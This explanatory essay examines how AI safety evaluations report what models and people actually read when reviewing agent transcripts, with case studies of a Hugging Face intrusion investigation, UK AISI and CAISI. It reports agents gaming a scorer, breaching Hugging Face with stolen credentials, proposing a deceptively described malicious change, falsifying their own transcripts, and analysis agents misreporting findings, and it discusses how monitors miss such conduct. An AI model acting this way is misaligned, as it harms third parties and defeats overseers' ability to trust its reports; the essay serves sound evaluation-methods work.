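# Reporting what an AI-assisted evaluation read, screened and left unread

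## What does it mean to say that an item was checked?

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves while doing it. Reports on these evaluations often contain a sentence like "we reviewed 10,000 transcripts", where a transcript is the written record of one test run. People use "reviewed" for several procedures that yield very different evidence. It can mean that people read all 10,000 transcripts in full, that a language model read them and people read the model's notes, or that a model answered one yes-or-no question about each. It can also mean that somebody searched the transcripts for a few keywords and opened the matches, or only that the transcripts sat in a database the reviewers could query.

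In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident over six days on OpenAI's premises, and write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "reviewed approximately 1300 transcripts in total". Other AI agents did most of the reading, and the three investigators themselves inspected a small number of excerpts that those agents had found. They explain this a little later in the report, but quoting that sentence alone could suggest that they read all the transcripts themselves.

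Lawyers had the same trouble when software began to sort the documents in large court cases. In *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2013) complained that people were using the same terms for different things, and proposed a common vocabulary. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that AI evaluation still has no standard approach to analysing logs.

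### Transcripts, tool calls and context windows

Many safety evaluations test agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. At each step the model writes some text, often including its reasoning, and usually makes a tool call, which is a request to the software to, for example, run a command or search the web. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The transcript contains the task instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and the tools' results.

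Such records can be very long. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 6,390 transcripts of agents based on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises. Many were as long as a novel. In the Hugging Face investigation, many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text, and a model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

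Evaluators use models to read transcripts because there are too many for people to read. At one hour each, 10,000 transcripts would take one person more than five working years. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which searched its own test runs for cheating, reports in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible with so many benchmarks and models. Models read faster, but Kirgis and colleagues concede that having the best ones read million-token transcripts several times can cost too much. Evaluators therefore economise on the model's reading as well as their own, and most of the ambiguity in "reviewed" comes from this.

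### An invented review

Suppose a developer runs an agent 10,000 times on a set of tasks. Reviewers want to know how many times the agent cheated, meaning it got a passing score by a method the task forbade. They obtain 9,600 transcripts. A model screens them all and flags 240 as likely cheating. People read those 240 in full and confirm that the agent cheated in 180. People also read in full 300 transcripts drawn at random from the 9,360 the model did not flag.

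People have therefore read 540 transcripts, which is 5.6% of those obtained and 5.4% of all the runs. The reviewers could write "we reviewed 10,000 runs", "we reviewed 9,600 transcripts" or "we reviewed 540 transcripts", and some people would defend each of these statements.

### The stages an item can reach

An *item* is whatever is under review, such as a transcript, a file, a web page or a paper. We distinguish nine stages of review, each of which supports a different claim.

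An item is *in the population* if the reviewers' conclusion extends to it, even if they never obtained it. Here the population is the 10,000 runs. Being in the population doesn't support any claim about an item; it only means the reviewers have to account for it. The 400 runs without a transcript matter because they may not resemble the rest. Some may have crashed, and others may have been removed during data cleaning. In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, the analysts filter out empty and incomplete runs while building their database. That filter is sensible for counting refusals, but it would also remove a run in which an agent crashed its own test while tampering with it.

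An item is *obtained* once the reviewers hold a copy. They can then say what material they had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), for example, state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review rests solely on the developer's internal report. Having a copy does not show that it is complete or that the obtained items represent the population. Both problems came up in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Most came from a text search for traces of the message board where the agents coordinated, and an unknown fraction of the transcripts broke off early. The search was a reasonable basis for conclusions about the agents on the board, but it would have been a poor one for conclusions about every agent launched.

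An *indexed* item is one whose text the software has stored so that a search can find it. The reviewers may say that their searches covered it, but nobody has yet judged its content. Software can index 9,600 transcripts without anyone opening one.

An item counts as *retrieved* when a search returns all or part of it. Agents do this often. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent, has a tool called Glob that finds files by pattern and another called Grep that searches their contents, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Retrieval shows that an item matched a particular query, not that it is relevant. A search can also miss a relevant item because its wording differs from the query.

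*Screened* means that a rule or a model has labelled the item to decide whether it needs closer reading. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts of hacking exercises for the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which the model had refused to go on. The search caught a few, but reading by hand then turned up clear refusals without any obvious keyword.

A model screen uses a question instead of keywords. In the set-up that Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documents, the model receives a transcript with numbered messages and a question, such as whether the assistant refused the user's request. It has to explain its answer, cite the messages it relied on, and finish with yes or no. CAISI had three models review each transcript for cheating and give every suspicion a confidence from 1 to 10, and its published results include the detections that averaged at least 5. After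 a screen like this, reviewers can report which model answered which question about every item, but they cannot conclude that the unflagged items are free of cheating, let alone of problems the models weren't asked about.

An item is *read in part by a model* when the model has been given some passages of it but not the whole. This is often deliberate. Everruns' *Read Tools & Context Economy*, written for one agent platform, recommends searching first and then reading only around the match. Dubois and colleagues suggest similar shortcuts for people, such as looking only at the start and end of some transcripts, or at about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. A partial reading can support a positive finding, since one passage in which an agent copies the answer key may be enough, but it cannot support a negative finding, because the unread part may contain what the evaluation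 was looking for.

At the stage *read in full by a model*, the reviewers may claim that one model was given the whole text, but not that it took everything in. Dubois and colleagues warn that models tend to lose track of material in the middle of long inputs, and that some start performing the task in the transcript instead of grading it.

A transcript can be both screened and read in full, since "screened" refers to the label and "read in full" to the amount of text. Screening does both if the whole transcript fits in the context window and the software leaves nothing out. However, Meridian Labs' scanner drops system messages (the standing instructions to the model under test) unless the analyst changes a setting. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody can classify this sort of cheating without the full set of instructions and constraints. If the task's rules were in the system message,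 the screening model had to judge cheating without seeing them. So the 9,600 transcripts in the invented review have been screened, but the counts don't show that a model read them in full.

The 540 transcripts were *read in full by a person*, so the reviewers can claim that somebody had the entire text and formed a judgement on it. That judgement may still be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found reasoning snippets and message-board entries hard to interpret without extensive surrounding context, and readers' attention lapses over a text as long as a novel.

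The last stage is a *finding confirmed by a second reader*, which means that another person has looked at the same material and reached the same conclusion about an item. Dubois and colleagues think one careful reader is enough for plain facts, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but want several for matters of judgement, ideally people who have not seen the screen's output. This independence is easy to lose in practice. A second reader who starts from the first reader's notes mostly confirms that the notes are plausible. Even independent agreement on a finding is not evidence about the items in which nobody found anything.

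### Hard cases

Some items sit awkwardly between stages, usually because a tool did less than its name suggests.

Tools that open files have length limits. The file reader in ToolRegistry Hub, a collection of tools for agents, returns 2,000 lines of a text file by default and at most 20 pages of a PDF per call. A text editor tool from Anthropic has an optional setting that cuts large files at a given number of characters. If an agent opens a 5,000-line transcript with a single call and a 2,000-line default, the model receives only the first 40%, but the log shows a successful call to a tool named "read". The agent would need two more calls, starting at lines 2,001 and 4,001, to read the rest. Everruns' reader makes this easier by reporting the total number of lines and whether it cut the text short, although the agent still has to decide to continue.

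When a search returns an excerpt from an item, the item has been retrieved and, if a model read the excerpt, partly read. For example, a search for "answer key" might return the line "I could just open the answer key". This shows only that the words occur in the item, because the agent may open the key or decide against it in the next message, which the excerpt doesn't include.

Agents can also delegate reading. In Claude Code, the Agent tool starts a sub-agent with its own context window. If the sub-agent reads a transcript in full and sends back a summary, the main agent and anyone relying on it have read only the summary. The stage therefore has to depend on who had the text. The agents that Wijk and colleagues used often managed large nested trees of sub-agents, and together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. A person could read all of that analysis and learn a great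 deal about the transcripts, but would still not have read the transcripts themselves.

When a transcript exceeds the model's context window, the software described in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* checks it in segments that each fit within 80% of the window. The model answers the same question about each segment separately, and the answers are then combined by a rule or by a model that writes a synthesis. The "any" rule returns yes if the answer for at least one segment is yes, and the "majority" rule returns the most common answer.

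A model has then read every word, but no single reader has seen the whole document. Suppose the agent learns in segment one that a certain file is off limits, and edits that file in segment four. Neither segment shows a breach on its own, so the "any" rule would not flag the item. Under the "majority" rule, even a blatant breach would be outvoted four to one if it fell within one segment of five. Dubois and colleagues make the related point that detecting inconsistency across a conversation requires the full context. The accurate description of such an item is "read in pieces", because "read in full" implies that one reader had all of it.

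### Precision, recall and elusion

The stages describe what happened to each item. They don't show how well the screen sorted the items, and the counts in the invented review show this only in part.

| | Real cases | Not real cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Not flagged | unknown | unknown | 9,360 |
| All screened | unknown | unknown | 9,600 |

The 400 runs without transcripts appear nowhere in this table.

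*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real cases. Here it is 180 ÷ 240, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of all real cases that the screen flagged. If *m* is the number of real cases among the 9,360 unflagged transcripts, recall is 180 ÷ (180 + *m*). *Elusion* is the share of unflagged items that are real cases, or *m* ÷ 9,360.

Recall and elusion both depend on *m*, but elusion can be low even when recall is also low. The unflagged pile is 39 times the size of the flagged one, so a small percentage of it is a lot of transcripts. If elusion were 1.9%, the screen would have missed as many cases as it found, and recall would be 50%.

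Checking the flagged transcripts establishes the screen's precision but not *m*. In a safety search, *m* matters more. Kirgis and colleagues argue that when the behaviour is rare, people can easily weed out false alarms by hand, so the evaluator should design the search to miss as little as possible. Dubois and colleagues accordingly tell analysts to sample the rest too if their screen reports only positive detections. Of the transcripts people read in the invented review, only the 300 drawn at random can be used to estimate *m*. Pooling them with the 240 flagged transcripts would bias the estimate, because the model picked those 240 for looking suspicious, and the rate of cheating in the combined 540 would be a poor guide to the rate in the whole set.

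All three measures also treat the human verdict as the truth. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) cites an older finding that when two people judge whether documents are relevant to a topic, one person's judgements have about 65% recall and 65% precision measured against the other's. Relevance is probably a vaguer notion than cheating on a test, so the figure may not apply here. Still, if only one person judged each of the 240 flagged transcripts, 75% is the rate at which that person agreed with the model, and a different reader might have confirmed 160 cases, or 200.

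## What do AI-assisted safety evaluations say they read?

Published evaluations seldom give counts as complete as those in the invented review. The Hugging Face investigation is a partial exception. In a long appendix on methods, Wijk and colleagues describe what their AI agents searched for, what people looked at afterwards, and which results nobody had time to study. Readers can work out from this which conclusions rest on a model's labels and which on a person's reading. AISI and CAISI have described their own similar searches more briefly.

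### What the investigators received

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI had set its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead. They found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

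OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the data OpenAI gave them. On their first visit, at the end of July, they started with about 80 transcripts and later received some 200 more, along with a full copy of the board. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell from them what share of the agents on the board had attacked.

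A second visit in early August added no transcripts. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for the board's location. Some were duplicates, and the total came to about 1,300. The copy of the board had 1.2 million entries but only about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, because the agents had split each file across hundreds or thousands of entries.

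A transcript of one million tokens contains very roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many of the transcripts were several times longer. On the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could in principle process 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each in under four minutes. The investigators' analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used an estimated $400,000 of free credits.

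### Who examined what

The table below sorts the material by the kind of examination it received.

| Material | Amount | Examination |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym agents launched | Tens of thousands | The investigators obtained transcripts only for agents connected with the board or the attack |
| Transcripts obtained | About 1,300 | GPT-5.6 Sol screened all of them for twelve kinds of behaviour, analysis agents read further in some, and people read selected passages |
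| Messages on the board | About 63,000 | Text patterns sorted them by type, models sorted the more important ones by project, and people read "many" |
| Files on the board | 5,855 identified | Software decoded 4,489, and the investigators ran or inspected far fewer |
| Other entries in the package store | 18.8 million | The investigators and an OpenAI researcher relied on a sample that GPT-5.6 Sol selected |

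The investigators call each of the twelve screens a sweep. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript one context window at a time, looking for one kind of behaviour, and listed the entries that showed it best. It explained each entry, rated its importance from 1 to 5, and justified the rating. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, searched the transcripts around them, sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript, and wrote up its conclusions. Because the sweeps read long transcripts in pieces, only this follow-up could consider the pieces together, and it started from the entries the sweep had listed.

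The investigators found it easier to run the sweeps than to read the results. They had no time to read much of the analysis from the fifth sweep, on large joint projects, or the sixth, on how the agents organised themselves in teams. They also had no time to read much of the ninth, on evading security checks, so they took their examples of evasion from an earlier run on about 285 transcripts. They quickly read the analysis from the fourth, on other organisations that the agents might have hacked along the way. Although a model screened all 1,300 transcripts for team structures, that screening supports very little because the investigators read so little of its analysis.

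Some of the most prominent findings come directly from a screening pass. The figure of 700 attackers is the count from the first sweep, but the investigators explain this only in the appendix, not in the opening summary where the figure appears. They also had analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analysis agents labeled 97 of them as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. This time the investigators warn beside the numbers that they had no time to inspect the labels in detail, so readers know to give the 97 less weight.

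Coverage also differs between findings. The investigators ran a model over only 10 to 30 transcripts to establish whether agents understood they were doing something unintended. They did this mostly on the first visit, and they admit they no longer remember every scan they ran then. The total of 1,300 is therefore an upper limit for any one question, and the number for some questions is about a fiftieth of that.

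The investigators say they read many messages and passages from many transcripts, but they don't say how many. An analysis agent had pointed out most of these to them. They also read some passages chosen at random and some that OpenAI staff recommended. The random passages are the most useful for judging the agents' work because they could reveal things the agents had overlooked. Finding no surprises would be reassuring if the investigators had read 500 random passages, but it would mean almost nothing if they had read five.

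Other figures are missing because OpenAI, citing intellectual property, redacted quantitative details in the passages about the number of agents and the length of the transcripts. Without them, an outsider cannot work out what share of all the text anyone examined in any way. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty, so some of the evidence appears only in paraphrase.

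### The completeness test

At first the investigators could not tell how much of the relevant activity their transcripts contained. The board gave them a good way to measure this, because it held a nearly independent record of what the agents had posted. The investigators could draw messages from it at random and look for the transcript of the agent that posted each one. If they could find transcripts for only a third of the messages, about two-thirds of the activity was missing.

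They first tried this on the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and an analysis agent traced three of those to their authors. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six of the same 15, so the result depends on how well someone searches as well as on what the data contain. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, kept the 300 or so that were most clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. It put the true share at roughly 30% because its search had missed some authors.

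This result led the investigators to warn OpenAI, in a draft sent on 7 August, that they could be missing important events. OpenAI then invited them back to work with a larger set of transcripts, which they used to correct some mistakes. For instance, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a term on the board, was a phase of a joint project, but learned that it was the name of an agent that had directed hundreds of others. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

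For the final set, the investigators drew 100 messages again and told an analysis agent to search exhaustively, and to try other methods whenever it failed. It traced 93 messages to the exact action that wrote them. For six more it found the likely agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript broke off too early or because a reset of the agent's computing environment had erased that stretch. It could not find the author of the remaining message. (The investigators' table lists seven messages in the middle group instead of six, and so adds up to 101. The figures here are those in their text.)

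The investigators conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The first figure is slightly higher than this sample alone can support, if that is all it rests on, because one miss in 100 could occur by luck even if the true miss rate were close to 5%. The second figure has some independent support. The investigators used a different method to estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

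Because the test starts from messages, it is also more likely to find agents that posted a lot, and it can never find an agent that only read the board. It doesn't cover agents that communicated through other channels, and the investigators found several of these. They rely mainly on OpenAI for the estimate that the board carried at least 95% of the messages sent through the package store. An analysis agent did the tracing, and the investigators' description of the test doesn't mention a person checking the 93 matches. A person could easily have checked a few by comparing each message with the command that posted it.

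A more important limit is that the test covers what the investigators obtained, not how well GPT-5.6 Sol read it. A set of transcripts can be 99% complete while the screen misses half the cases in it. The investigators describe no comparable test for the sweeps, and most of what they know about misses comes from finding them by chance. An early sweep for deception missed all the falsified transcripts. A later sweep for tampering, with follow-up work, identified 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a tool call appear to do something it had not done. Even this missed several cases they know of, including one by the agent that founded the board, so they expect the true number to be somewhat higher.

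The sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten hits, and the investigators accept between three and six of them, so its precision was between 30% and 60%. Its recall is unknown, and the investigators' finding that agents very rarely thought of alerting anyone depends on it, because each case the sweep missed would weaken that finding.

Falsified transcripts are a problem for human readers too. In one transcript an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" and the command never ran. Someone could read all of such a transcript and still be wrong about what happened. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but they note that successful enough tampering might leave no trace.

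### Errors by the analysis agents

The investigators disclose several mistakes by their own agents. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a figure for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. They asked a further agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up.

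GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another analysis agent, running the same model, review the episode, but it made the account worse by saying that the first write-up might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators suspect that their overall picture may be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

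Another reason GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of reader is that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Dubois and colleagues warn that models used as graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Wijk and colleagues say they had no protection against an analysis agent that deliberately misled them. They noticed no lying, but are not confident they would have noticed it.

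Another weakness is in a footnote, where the investigators write that their figures for the 18.8 million entries that were not messages come from "a random sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol". They don't say how the model selected the entries or how many it selected. The sample was random if the model wrote a program that drew entries with a random number generator. But if the model picked entries that looked typical, the sample was not random, and nobody can calculate how far off the figures might be.

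They concede that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But they write that, with this much data, a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. The arithmetic supports this, since three people reading twelve hours a day for six days could together finish about four transcripts of a million tokens each.

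This reply justifies handing over most of the reading, but it is less convincing as a reason to skip quick tasks, such as counting the passages people read. The investigators could also have run fewer sweeps and used the time saved to read random passages that no sweep had flagged. Some of the gaps came from the terms of access, because the investigators could consult the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices and did much of the writing elsewhere. In one anecdote, other agents press an agent to sacrifice its task for an experiment. The analysis agent's notes didn't make clear whether the pressured agent did so, and by the time the investigators added the story to their report, they could no longer check the transcript.

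Meanwhile, OpenAI staff were running their own monitoring systems over the transcripts to look for severe deception. They told the investigators that they had not identified anything notable in the transcripts scanned so far. Wijk and colleagues report this without saying how many transcripts had been scanned. A reader also cannot tell whether the monitors would have caught the falsified tool calls.

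### UK AISI's 6,390 transcripts

In more routine work, too, a large total can hide big differences in how much was read. UK AISI introduces its study of agents attempting hacking exercises as an "analysis of almost 6,400 transcripts". In the full case study, it explains that it used several methods, and only the simplest covered every transcript.

Software counted the messages in each of the 6,390 transcripts, sorted the messages by type and tallied the tool calls. People read a sample of failed attempts from ten of the 71 exercises, but UK AISI does not say how many they read. A language model, GPT-4.1, then checked a subset of transcripts for particular statements, such as a claim that the task could not be solved with the information provided. UK AISI mentions ten failed attempts for each of nine models, or 90 transcripts (1.4% of the total). It also scanned successful attempts but does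 not say how many. If there were another 90, the share scanned would still be under 3%.

UK AISI gave GPT-4.1 these transcripts one message at a time, because it had first tried scanning entire transcripts and found the results less reliable. It also left out the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. UK AISI spot-checked some positive and some negative labels, then treated all the labels as correct in its charts. Scanning the 90 failed attempts cost about £300. At the same rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £21,000, though the actual cost would probably have been lower because failed attempts tend to be the longest.

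The researchers found the most serious fault in the data by charting transcript lengths. About 30% of the attempts by one model, which UK AISI calls B4, ran to around 800 messages. When they looked into these attempts, they found that 95% of the model's messages were variants of a refusal. B4 had typically entered them with the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. Counting messages works well for finding a fault that changes transcript length this much, but it would not reveal an agent that cheated in a run of ordinary length.

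AISI's shorter account does not mention this fault. According to that account, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered the provider's policy detector in 30%. The case study attributes both figures to the same model, B5, and also reports that B4 refused in 30% of its attempts. The shorter account links to the case study, but anyone who quotes only the shorter account will understate the problem.

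UK AISI acknowledges that its approach was limited. It would have liked to scan every transcript, follow a fixed procedure for reading by hand, and sample in a way that put statistical bounds on how common each problem was. It also recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks along with their scores, and that readers come to expect them.

### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI (2025) gave its three screening models far more information. Each received the formatted transcript, including the system messages, tool calls and tool responses. Each also received a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what did and did not count and an "other" category for anything new, as well as the original score and information about the intended solution. A model with information about the intended solution can detect that an agent has taken a different route, which GPT-4.1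 could hardly have done from a single message.

CAISI's cut-off, an average confidence of 5 out of 10, removes false alarms but also some real cases. How many real cases it removes depends on how CAISI scores models that don't flag a case, which its description of the tool doesn't specify. Suppose one model flags an agent for cheating with a confidence of 10, and the other two don't flag it. If the missing scores count as zero, the average is 3.3 and the case is dropped. If CAISI averages only the scores that the models gave, the average is 10 and the case stays in.

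In its description of the tool, CAISI explains the models' part in the work but does not say how many transcripts they screened, how many detections fell below the threshold, or how many transcripts a person opened to confirm a detection or look for a missed one. The models had to cite message numbers and justify their scores, so a person checking a detection would know where to start.

### Seven recommended steps

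UK AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations have since agreed on a procedure, which Dubois and colleagues describe in detail. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes its contribution as lessons from the search for cheating. The examples use Inspect Scout, a free tool built by UK AISI and Meridian Labs. It runs *scanners*, functions that take part of a transcript and return a label or a number. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists some of the built-in scanners, including ones for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to tools that do not exist.

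In the first four steps, analysts decide what they want to find out, organise the transcripts in a database, inspect some of them, and turn their question into signals a scanner can detect. For the inspection, Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing transcripts of different lengths and scores. They also recommend looking at runs that came close to a message limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Transcripts chosen this way can reveal problems but cannot show how common they are, and Dubois and colleagues say that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

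In the fifth step the analysts build the scanner. Scanners sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript, so the analysts should make them cite the passage. They should also define every grade in words and run the scanner again to check that it gives the same answer. In the sixth step they compare the scanner's labels with human ones on a set of transcripts that includes passes, failures, uncertain cases and every grade. They have to repeat this comparison if they switch to another model, since models respond differently to the same instructions.

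The paper's worked example shows how hard it is to follow all of this. Dubois and colleagues collected 1,247 transcripts and built a scanner with four grades, from no refusal to a persistent refusal that prevents any attempt. The researcher labelled the validation set personally, reasoning that refusal is relatively objective. But people could easily disagree about the two middle grades, which are for agents that show some reluctance and agents that avoid the task without openly refusing. Dubois and colleagues themselves recommend several raters for subjective questions.

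The earlier studies are also weakest at the sixth step. UK AISI used only spot checks, and Wijk and colleagues report no set of human labels for any of their twelve sweeps. They checked their time estimates more thoroughly. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so they estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours, with a median error of about 12 seconds. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. A computer could supply the right answer for most of these checks, but a person has to read the passage and its context to judge whether an agent was deceiving a human, and each judgement takes time.

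Software can reduce that effort. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that builds on Inspect Scout and links every scanner result to the turn of the transcript it came from, so a reader can go straight from a label to the evidence. This helps readers check positive results but not find missed cases, which have no label and so no link.

The seventh step is to use the results to fix the evaluation or as data for further research. In UK AISI's summary, none of the seven steps includes publishing how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, or how often the scanner's results differed from a human's. An evaluator could follow the whole procedure carefully and still report only that it had analysed 6,390 transcripts.

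## What is lost when a model screens instead of reading in full?

A model that screens a transcript can miss the decisive passage because the search didn't return it, the software cut it off, or the model received it and overlooked it. Suppose that in one of the 9,360 unflagged transcripts of the invented review, the agent opened the answer key at message 412. If the screen searched for "answer key" and the agent wrote only "solutions.json", the model never received that message. If the software stopped at message 400, the model didn't receive it either, although the log shows that it opened the transcript. If the whole transcript fitted in the context window, the model may have passed over message 412 among a thousand similar ones and answered no.

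A transcript can go unflagged because the search missed the relevant text or because the model received the text and overlooked it. Reviewers see the same unflagged transcript either way, but a better search would help only in the first case and a better model only in the second.

### When the passage never reached the model

*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors models make when they sort research papers without the full text. The papers were about human-AI teaming, where "team" can mean one doctor taking advice from software or four clinicians working together around it. Coders read 86 papers in full and labelled each by the kind of evidence it offered. A paper was "core" if it reported direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. Other labels covered papers that only helped to explain a mechanism, gave background,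 or did not describe the arrangement well enough to classify.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then each sorted the same papers twice. In both runs they had the title and abstract. One run added the venue and year, and the other added the search terms that had matched and the reason the paper had passed an initial screen. Shi and colleagues could retrieve abstracts for only 40 of the 86 papers, so for the rest the models had little more than a title.

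All four runs gave the same label to 53 papers, and 17 of those labels (32%) differed from the label from full-text reading. When the models classified who was working with whom, the runs agreed on 59 papers and differed from the full-text label on 20 of them (34%).

Agreement between models, which reviewers often treat as confirmation, is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. If the four runs had made independent errors at their actual rates on a yes-or-no question, they would have agreed on about 15% of the papers, and about 83% of the agreed labels would have been right. They actually agreed on 62% of the papers, and 68% of those labels were right. They agreed so often because they all worked from the same limited evidence, and a title that misled one run tended to mislead the others.

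Claude Opus 5, the better model, matched the full-text label for 58 papers in its best run. It was right on 36 of the 53 papers where all the runs agreed (68%) and 22 of the other 33 (67%), so agreement with the other runs gave almost no information about whether its label was right. Agreement was more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on only about 30% of the papers where the runs differed, but a third of the agreed labels were still wrong. It also expressed high confidence in about half of its labels for who was working with whom, and those were right less often than its medium-confidence labels.

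Shi and colleagues chose papers where they expected this kind of confusion, so the 32% is not a general error rate. Two of their own coders agreed on only 13 of the 16 screening decisions they both made, so another careful reader might have sided with the models on a few of the 17. The models never received the full texts, so nobody knows how many of their errors they would have corrected by reading them. A fifth model given the same titles and abstracts would probably have corrected very few. Similarly, three models that judge a transcript from the same excerpt would probably correct very few of one another's errors.

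### Excerpts, filters and the whole document

A model may not always do better with the whole document. Hillebrand, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SARA*, tested this on corporate sustainability reports, which auditors must check against a long list of legal requirements. For each requirement, a model had to pick out the passages that addressed it. Experts had already identified these passages for 874 requirements in two reports. The researchers gave the same model, GPT-5.4, either excerpts from a search, the full report, or only the passages on the requirement's topic.

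| Text given to the model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from a search | 42.2% | 68.0% | 45.7% | $53 |
| Full report | 44.2% | 70.2% | 47.5% | $126 |
| Passages on the same topic | 48.6% | 70.6% | 50.6% | $20 |

The experts' passages count as the real cases for precision and recall. F1 combines the two into one score. All three are averages over the requirements.

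Recall was about two points lower with the search than with the full report. But the model missed about 30% of the experts' passages even when given the full report, so poor retrieval explains only a small part of what it missed. Another expert might have agreed with the model on some of that 30%. With the topic filter, the model did slightly better on every measure than with the full report, at about a sixth of the cost. Hillebrand and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the model having less irrelevant text to search through.

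Unlike a keyword search, the filter has a model read every passage and assign it to one or more topics. It keeps any passage whose topic is uncertain, and if it finds no candidates for a requirement, the model gets the full report. The evidence is limited. The system's developers ran the test and give no margins of error, and they used only two reports, so the difference in recall between the filter and the full text could easily be chance. They scored the choice of passages, not the model's verdict on whether the company had met the requirement.

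A search does much worse when the answer is spread over the whole text. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about transcripts of a role-playing game, such as how often the players cast a certain kind of spell. Each session was about 55,000 tokens long. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower with a search tool and up to five steps than with the transcripts in its context window. Checking whether an agent ever opened the answer key is closer to the auditors' task, and a good filter may be enough for it, but counting how often the agent discussed the scorer is more like counting spells.

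### When the software cuts off the text or the answer

Text is lost when file readers stop after 2,000 lines, and it can also be lost during long jobs. When an agent's context window fills up, the software often replaces the earlier contents with a summary, a step developers call compaction. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. An analysis agent that has worked through thirty transcripts may have only a few lines left about the first. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can now keep notes and search its earlier context windows, but it still has to detect that something is missing before it will search for it.

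A model can also fail to give an answer. Bertsch and colleagues also built a synthetic test in which models had to classify and count hundreds or thousands of short texts. With inputs of about 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it used up its output allowance on reasoning. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and mostly declined the others as impossible or impractical. A screen would produce the same blanks on long transcripts. If the software records a blank as "not flagged", the transcript is grouped with the other unflagged ones although no model has judged it.

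Reviewers can easily find most of these losses by comparing the length of each transcript with the amount of text the software sent and by counting the blanks, but it is harder to find out what a model overlooked.

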